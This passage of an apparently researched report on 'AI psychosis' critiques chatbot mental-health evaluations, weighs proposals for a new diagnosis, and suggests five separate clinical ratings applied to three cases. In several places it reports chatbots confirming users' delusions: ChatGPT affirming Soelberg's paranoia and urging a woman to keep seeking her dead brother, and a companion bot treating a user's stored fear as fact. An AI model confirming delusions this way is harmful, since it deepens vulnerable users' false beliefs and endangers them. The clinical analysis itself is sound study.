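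One weakness of the replay method is that the new model has to continue a conversation that an older chatbot has already led astray, whereas in real use it might have objected at the start. The grader is also imperfect and, as an OpenAI model, might favour replies from other OpenAI models. The scores may not apply to the models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released since these tests, particularly as newer models did not always do better in this one.

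### Whether better replies mean less harm

OpenAI also reported large improvements on its own tests. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable replies in conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania rose from 27% for the August version of GPT-5 to 93% for the October version. For emotional reliance, it rose from 51% to 98%. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores were bound to be low.

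Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o on difficult mental health conversations found a smaller change, 39% fewer undesirable replies. They agreed on 71–77% of replies. If half the replies were undesirable, two clinicians would agree 50% of the time by chance, so their kappa would be only about 0.4 to 0.5.

OpenAI has published no figures on whether users became healthier after the October update. Fewer endorsements of delusions would probably help some people. But they would do nothing about lost sleep, and a user who dislikes a chatbot's objections can switch to another.

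OpenAI could test this by giving an update to a random half of its users a month before the rest. With 400 million people in each half, about 280,000 in each would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week at the old rate. Even a 1% difference between these two numbers would be distinguishable from chance. OpenAI would also have to check whether the update had changed people's health or only what they wrote. If a chatbot stops asking about someone's cosmic mission, that person will write about it less, even if they believe in it as firmly as before.

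## One new diagnosis or several separate ratings

Chat logs and scripted tests record what users and chatbots write, but a clinician also needs a name for what is wrong with the patient. Some researchers want a new diagnosis, but the proposals so far meet few of the usual requirements and would group together people who need different help. Rating the main features of each case separately would record those differences, though nobody has yet shown that this would help patients.

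### Proposals for a new category

Preda, a psychiatrist at the University of California, Irvine, makes the fullest proposal in *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda*, a podcast that AI software generated from his October 2025 article and that he checked for accuracy. He edits *Psychiatric News*, which published both. His proposed syndrome, AI-induced psychosis, combines psychotic symptoms with marked changes in mood, sleep, appetite and behaviour. Many patients believe that the chatbot is alive, but the diagnosis does not require this belief. Heavy chatbot use must begin a few days to a few months before the symptoms.

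Preda compares the syndrome to monomania, a diagnosis the French psychiatrist Jean-Étienne Esquirol described in 1819. A person with monomania had one fixed idea, as in depression, but was excited about it, as in mania. Preda argues that in AI-induced psychosis, thoughts stay on the chatbot and the story that has developed around it, rather than jumping from one subject to the next as they do in ordinary mania.

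Preda illustrates how the fixed idea might form with an invented patient called Brandon, a composite of several real tragedies. Brandon is 42 and isolated, and he talks to a companion chatbot for hours every night. On Monday he mentions a vague fear that a co-worker is sabotaging him, and the chatbot's memory feature stores it. By Wednesday the chatbot treats the sabotage as fact, so he never has to defend the idea.

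The best argument for the new diagnosis is that it could help doctors choose a treatment and predict recovery. Preda recommends stopping chatbot use at once, and says that patients who do so seem to regain contact with reality faster than people with other psychoses. But the evidence is a small number of case reports, and Preda calls his ideas preliminary.

Au Yeung and colleagues define AI psychosis much more broadly, as any adverse psychological or psychiatric symptoms that begin or get worse after intense or prolonged use of generative AI. They think "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation" might be more precise (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots), but keep the popular name for simplicity. Their definition usefully includes mood disorders and emotional dependence, which a search for delusions would miss. They admit that nobody knows whether these problems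 form one spectrum or several distinct conditions.

*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* defends "AI-induced psychosis" as a working label and contrasts it with schizophrenia. A person with schizophrenia may hear a voice that nobody else can hear. A chatbot user reads real words on a screen and misunderstands where they come from or what they mean. This difference is real, but it also separates schizophrenia from delusions about newspapers, where the words are real too.

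The same review lists four kinds of case the label probably covers: a psychotic illness that happens to have AI as its theme, a psychosis triggered by AI-related stress in a vulnerable person, an overvalued idea reinforced by a chatbot, and a mood disorder with delusions about AI. It concedes that existing reports aren't enough to distinguish them. Their treatments differ, which is a strong argument against using one label for all four.

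### Objections to the label

In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Kasper Møller Nielsen of the University of Copenhagen and Lucy Osler, the philosopher who wrote about Chail and his chatbot, argue against a new diagnosis. Their main objection is that the category is too broad. For example, a person with generalised anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps worse after long chatbot sessions would meet Au Yeung's definition of AI psychosis, even if they knew the worry was excessive and had not lost touch with reality.

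Nielsen and Osler also object to grouping patients by what their delusions are about. People with delusional disorder, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease may all be convinced that their neighbours are spying on them, but nobody proposes "neighbour psychosis" as a diagnosis. They criticise the word "induced" too, because it suggests that the chatbot was enough to make the person ill. They compare it to "job loss psychosis", which would present one source of stress as the whole explanation.

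One of Nielsen and Osler's arguments about cause is weaker. They suggest that we might expect far more cases if chatbots could produce psychosis by themselves, but a small effect would be very hard to see in national statistics.

Nielsen and Osler also worry about stigma. Someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot may not tell a doctor for fear of being called psychotic, and so miss help they need for something else. Yet the two authors see one good use for the term "AI psychosis", which is putting pressure on AI companies. Journalists can use it that way in headlines without a diagnostic code, so this is no reason to put AI psychosis in a manual.

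They describe "existential drift" rather than a diagnosis. This is a gradual change in a person's sense of what is real and ordinary. Other people normally keep this sense steady, because they see the world from their own position and sometimes disagree. A chatbot has no position of its own but replies as though it shared the user's. Most users also hear from many other people, but an isolated user could drift far from everyone else without feeling alone. Drift need not be an illness, and they argue that it becomes psychosis only when the person can no longer step back from their own view. Cults can also produce drift.

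Existential drift helps to explain why some users don't notice how far they have moved away from other people. The idea is speculative, as Nielsen and Osler say, and they offer no way to measure it. The Examination of Anomalous World Experience, an interview that Louis Sass and colleagues published in 2017, might be a place to start, since it covers changes in how real or familiar the world seems. Until someone tries it on chatbot users, clinicians can't use existential drift to tell patients apart.

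Hamilton Morrin's group prefers a narrower term, "AI-associated delusions", which avoids the causal claim in "induced". Augustin and colleagues, who include Morrin, use it only for persistent false beliefs that a user and a chatbot built up together over many exchanges. They exclude emotional instability, excessive trust in AI and general distress, so anxiety alone no longer qualifies.

But the definition may now be too narrow. The raters in the Vanderbilt study could identify at most one co-authored delusion from doctors' notes, so applying the definition strictly would exclude nearly all of their 28 patients with AI psychosis. A doctor who has not seen the chat log usually can't apply the definition.

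### Five tests of a diagnosis

In 1970 Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, psychiatrists at Washington University in St. Louis, proposed five tests of whether a psychiatric diagnosis is valid. These tests shaped the modern American diagnostic manual. The table applies them to AI-induced psychosis and to substance-induced psychosis, the most similar accepted diagnosis.

| Test | AI-induced psychosis | Substance-induced psychosis |
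|---|---|---|
| Clinical description: patients share a recognisable picture | Delusions are typical; mood, sleep and hallucinations vary | Differs from drug to drug |
| Laboratory studies: some test picks the patients out | None | Drug tests show exposure but not cause |
| Delimitation: the criteria keep out people with other disorders | Most published patients fit an existing disorder | The criteria exclude psychoses that came before the drug or long outlast it |
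| Follow-up: patients have a similar course and keep the diagnosis | Little information beyond a few months | Many patients later get a different diagnosis |
| Family study: the disorder runs in families | None | Relatives have more drug problems and somewhat more psychosis |

Some of these tests are harsh, since schizophrenia has no laboratory test either and family studies are an odd way to check a condition defined by exposure to a product. The failures on delimitation and follow-up matter more. Olisaeloka and colleagues write that AI psychosis does not map directly onto existing diagnostic categories. That is true, but only because the label covers mania, poisoning, early schizophrenia and several other things.

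Robins and Guze thought follow-up was especially informative. They used it to argue that people diagnosed with schizophrenia who recovered well had a different illness, not a mild form of the same one. If some patients with AI psychosis turn out to have schizophrenia while others are well within a month, the same reasoning would split AI psychosis into separate illnesses.

Follow-up could also show that Preda is right. Researchers would compare his patients with other first-episode patients of the same age who had slept as badly and received the same treatment. If 60% of the chatbot group recovered within three months, against 40% of the others, a study would need about 100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 28 patients in the Vanderbilt study came from more than three years of records.

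Substance-induced psychosis shows how much evidence an "induced" diagnosis needs. Researchers have given THC, the main psychoactive ingredient of cannabis, to healthy volunteers and produced brief psychotic symptoms. They can vary the dose and wait for the drug to wear off. An equivalent experiment with chatbots would be unethical. But a chat log records exposure far better than a urine test, because it gives the time and content of every message.

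Even with this evidence, the drug diagnosis often changes later. Marie Starzer and colleagues used national registers to follow Danish patients with substance-induced psychosis, and reported in 2018 that about a third later received a diagnosis of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. For many of these people, the drug may have triggered or revealed an illness they were already likely to develop. A diagnosis of AI-induced psychosis would probably be at least as likely to change.

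A name like "AI psychosis" also identifies only one cause. In the case of the man who had taken psilocybin, Shah and Morrin thought ChatGPT was one of several factors that affected his behaviour and his cooperation with treatment. Replacing his diagnosis, which records the drugs but not the chatbot, with "AI psychosis" would leave out the drugs.

### Existing lists of harms

Researchers in computing have tried to classify the harms of chatbots without diagnosing anyone. Several of their lists mix people's conditions with what happened to them. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) sorts cases under addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. Its addiction cases include a 76-year-old retiree with cognitive impairment who became infatuated with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". He set out to meet her, believing she was a real woman, and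 died after a fall on the way. That false belief seems much more important in his case than any inability to stop chatting.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which draws its categories from social media posts, has separate categories for dependence and for grief over a lost companion. But it groups suicidal thoughts, self-harm, delusions and psychosis as one kind of crisis. If the count in that category doubled, readers couldn't tell whether more people had become deluded or more had become suicidal.

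Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, come closer to separate ratings. They drew up one list of 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance and another of 35 harms, and applied both to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but harm in only 10.5%, a difference that a single "unhealthy use" score would have hidden.

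The two lists are bound to overlap, however, because "dependency" and "attachment" count as harms and emotional dependence is also on the list of behaviours. The most frequent behaviour was telling the chatbot about one's private life, which is the intended use of a companion app. Most of the conversations were also short. Among the 63 people whose logs had usable dates, half had a history that spanned no more than about two or three hours. Nguyen and colleagues could identify a harm only if it showed in the conversation, and none of the harms they found was a delusion.

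Other schemes focus on the chatbot. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes a taxonomy in which a companion can cause harm directly, encourage the user to do harm, provide the means, or support harmful behaviour that the user began. These roles help assign responsibility, but they can't distinguish a deluded user from an angry one. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) codes each message from a vulnerable user together with the chatbot's reply. This is better than coding replies alone, because "I believe you" means something different after a report of bullying than after a claim to be the Messiah. Researchers would still need another way to measure the user's health.

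### Reporting harms as doctors report side effects

Another approach is to collect reports first and classify them later, as regulators do with drug side effects. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes the term "digital adverse event" for any unintended negative outcome that follows the use of a digital system, whether or not the system caused it. Each report would describe the type of problem, its presumed mechanism, its severity, the user's vulnerabilities and the system's features.

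This is a sensible structure for a report, and it doesn't force dependence and psychosis into one category. The entry requirement is a problem because chatbots have so many users that many breakdowns, divorces and suicides will follow chatbot use by chance. A register could reveal an unusual pattern, such as a cluster of cases after one update, but it could not show how often chatbots do harm.

Existing records of chatbot harms are limited. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists the types of harm only as "psychological" and "physical (death)". Reiter (2026) points out in *AI in Healthcare* that governments do not require anyone to report chatbot incidents, and that most people have never heard of the groups that collect reports. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls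 for a public register that patients, relatives and health workers could all use.

Clinical trials have the same problem on a smaller scale. According to *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities*, researchers who test digital mental health treatments have no agreed way to identify and report harms, and they rarely use the taxonomies that others have proposed. Gomez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying, Monitoring, and Reporting Adverse Events in Digital Mental Health*, set out a minimum standard for trials in the United Kingdom. This standard should help, but the people in the published cases were using ordinary chatbots at home, without a trial team monitoring them.

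### Five separate ratings

The scheme below is this report's own combination of existing measures, and nobody has tested it. A clinician would still make an ordinary diagnosis where one fits, and would add five ratings.

| Rating | Existing measure | What the rater records |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Brown Assessment of Beliefs Scale | How sure the person is, and how open to evidence |
| Other psychotic or manic symptoms | Parts of the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, and the Young Mania Rating Scale | Hallucinations, disorganised thinking, raised mood, energy and need for sleep |
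| Control over use | The three features of gaming disorder, adapted to chatbots | Failed attempts to stop, neglect of other activities, continued use despite harm |
| Chatbot's role | Catalyst, amplifier, co-author and object, plus the 0-to-2 score for confirming delusions | Each role as yes, no or unknown, from the chat log if possible |
| Outcome | Standard measures of daily functioning and suicide risk | Work, relationships, hospital care, self-harm and violence, with dates |

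Jane Eisen, Katharine Phillips and colleagues published the Brown scale in 1998. A clinician asks about one specific belief and scores six items from 0 to 4: conviction, what the person thinks others make of the belief, how they explain disagreement, how fixed the belief is, how hard they try to disprove it, and whether they recognise a psychological cause. A belief counts as delusional if the total is at least 18 out of 24 and conviction scores the maximum of 4. Because total certainty is not enough by itself, the Brown scale avoids one weakness of the 0-to-6 scale that Girgis describes.

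For chatbot users, the scale should add a separate note on whether the person has looked for evidence outside the chatbot. Someone who keeps asking a sycophantic chatbot whether their theory is sound is trying to test it, but the test is poor because the chatbot tends to agree.

The second rating has to leave out delusions, or a strong belief would count twice. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* suggests adapting the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, a standard 30-item measure for schizophrenia, into a new scale for AI-induced psychosis. For now, it would be better to use some of the original items unchanged, so that researchers could compare chatbot users directly with other patients.

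Assessing control over use requires an interview, because people don't usually tell a chatbot that they have stayed on longer than they intended. When Nguyen and colleagues coded their conversations, agreement among raters was lowest for compulsive return to the chatbot (0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against a median of 0.76), and they found only one instance of it. They also mention a questionnaire, LLM-D12, that separates reliance on AI for tasks from emotional dependence on it, but neither is the same as being unable to stop.

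Suicide and violence belong under outcome because they can follow any pattern on the other four ratings. Nielsen and Osler list the best-known cases of what people call AI psychosis, including those of Stein-Erik Soelberg and Sewell Setzer III. Soelberg, the man with the Chinese food receipt, killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had repeatedly confirmed his paranoid beliefs. Setzer died by suicide at 14, and his mother's lawsuit describes him as deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrawn from the rest of his life. An attachment like that is not a delusion, so filing both cases under psychosis would wrongly suggest that checking for delusions is enough to find teenagers at risk.

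### Three cases rated

The table rates three people on the scheme. The ratings are rough, since they rely on published accounts that nobody wrote for this purpose.

| Rating | Allan Brooks, mid-May 2025 | Woman, 26, at her first admission | Woman who asked about the same ache 20 times a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Strong but open to doubt; about 14 of 24 | Conviction probably 4; other items not recorded | Worry about illness; no fixed false belief reported |
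| Other symptoms | Little sleep or food, grandiosity; professionals disagree about mania | Agitation, pressured speech, rapidly changing ideas, almost no sleep | Anxiety; no psychotic or manic symptoms reported |
| Control over use | Unclear: he was not trying to stop | Unclear: heavy use for a short time | Probably poor; attempts to stop not recorded |
| Chatbot's role | Co-author, possibly catalyst; confirmed the belief | Co-author and object; catalyst or amplifier disputed; mostly confirmed the belief | Possibly amplifier; replies accurate |
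| Outcome | Work suffered; belief ended within an hour of a good counterargument; suicidal thoughts afterwards | Seven days in hospital, recovery, relapse after three months | Anxiety possibly worse; not measured |

On the belief scale, Brooks might have scored 3 for conviction, 2 for his view of what others thought, 3 for explaining away the experts' silence, 2 for fixity, 1 for efforts to disprove the theory and 3 for insight. That makes 14, well short of the 18 needed to classify him as delusional. Another rater might give him 12 or 16, but would have to score several items much higher to reach 18.

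The chatbot's replies to the 26-year-old woman need more than one score. UCSF quotes ChatGPT encouraging her to keep looking for her dead brother: "It's just waiting for you to knock again in the right rhythm." That reply would get a 2 for confirming a delusion, while the warning that ChatGPT could never replace him would get a 0. An average of 1 would describe neither reply, so the rater should record how many replies got each score.

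The woman with the ache is the hardest case for any scheme that rates only what chatbots write. The accurate replies she received would score 0, the best possible result, on the scale for confirming delusions. Only the rating for control would reflect the repetition.

Au Yeung's broad definition could cover all three people, though only the second was clearly psychotic. Brooks's case fits Preda's syndrome rather well, even though his therapist did not think he was psychotic. He had one fixed idea, lost sleep and appetite, had used the chatbot heavily beforehand and recovered quickly. The woman in hospital fits the syndrome less well because her ideas changed rapidly, which Preda associates with ordinary mania.

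Morrin's narrower term rightly excludes the woman with the ache. But it would probably cover the 26-year-old's first episode and not her second, because the delusions in the second arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. She would no longer fit the category within three months, even though she still believed much the same thing about her brother.

These differences affect treatment. Brooks needed someone qualified to check his theory, and later he needed help with shame and suicidal thoughts. The 26-year-old needed sleep and an antipsychotic. The third woman probably needs help tolerating uncertainty, which is a standard part of therapy for health anxiety. A doctor who knew only that all three had "AI psychosis" couldn't tell which treatment each of them needed.

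Separate ratings also make it easier to see where clinicians disagree. Nina Vasan, who saw signs of mania in Brooks's chat log, and the therapist who met him later would give different scores for manic symptoms, but they might well agree about his belief, his use of the chatbot and its role.

### What the scheme would have to prove

A scheme with five ratings will always separate more people than one label, but it is useful only if it is reliable. Two clinicians who independently interview the same patient and read the same log should usually give similar ratings. In the DSM-5 field trials, agreement (kappa) was 0.46 for schizophrenia and only 0.28 for major depression, so a kappa of about 0.6 on each rating would be good by those standards. The rating of the chatbot's role is the most likely to fall short, since the clinicians in the survey by Morrin and colleagues reached a kappa of only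 0.35 on whether an illness was new.

The ratings also have to predict something. With so many scores, one of them will probably match the outcome by luck, so researchers should write down their predictions in advance. Four seem worth testing:

- People with strong beliefs but few other symptoms will change their minds more often than other patients when an expert goes through the evidence with them.
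- Among people with manic symptoms, treatment for mania will make more difference than limits on chatbot use.
- People with poor control will still use the chatbot heavily after any delusion has gone.
- A supervised break will help most when the log shows that the chatbot kept confirming the belief.

Testing the last prediction needs a trial that randomly assigns some patients to take a break from the chatbot. An ordinary follow-up study could test the others by rating patients at the start, after a month and after a year.

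The results could also count against the scheme. If belief, manic symptoms and loss of control nearly always rose and fell together, they would look like parts of one syndrome, and Preda's case would be much stronger. If the five ratings predicted recovery no better than the usual diagnosis plus a note about chatbot use, clinicians would do better to use the diagnosis and note because they take less time.
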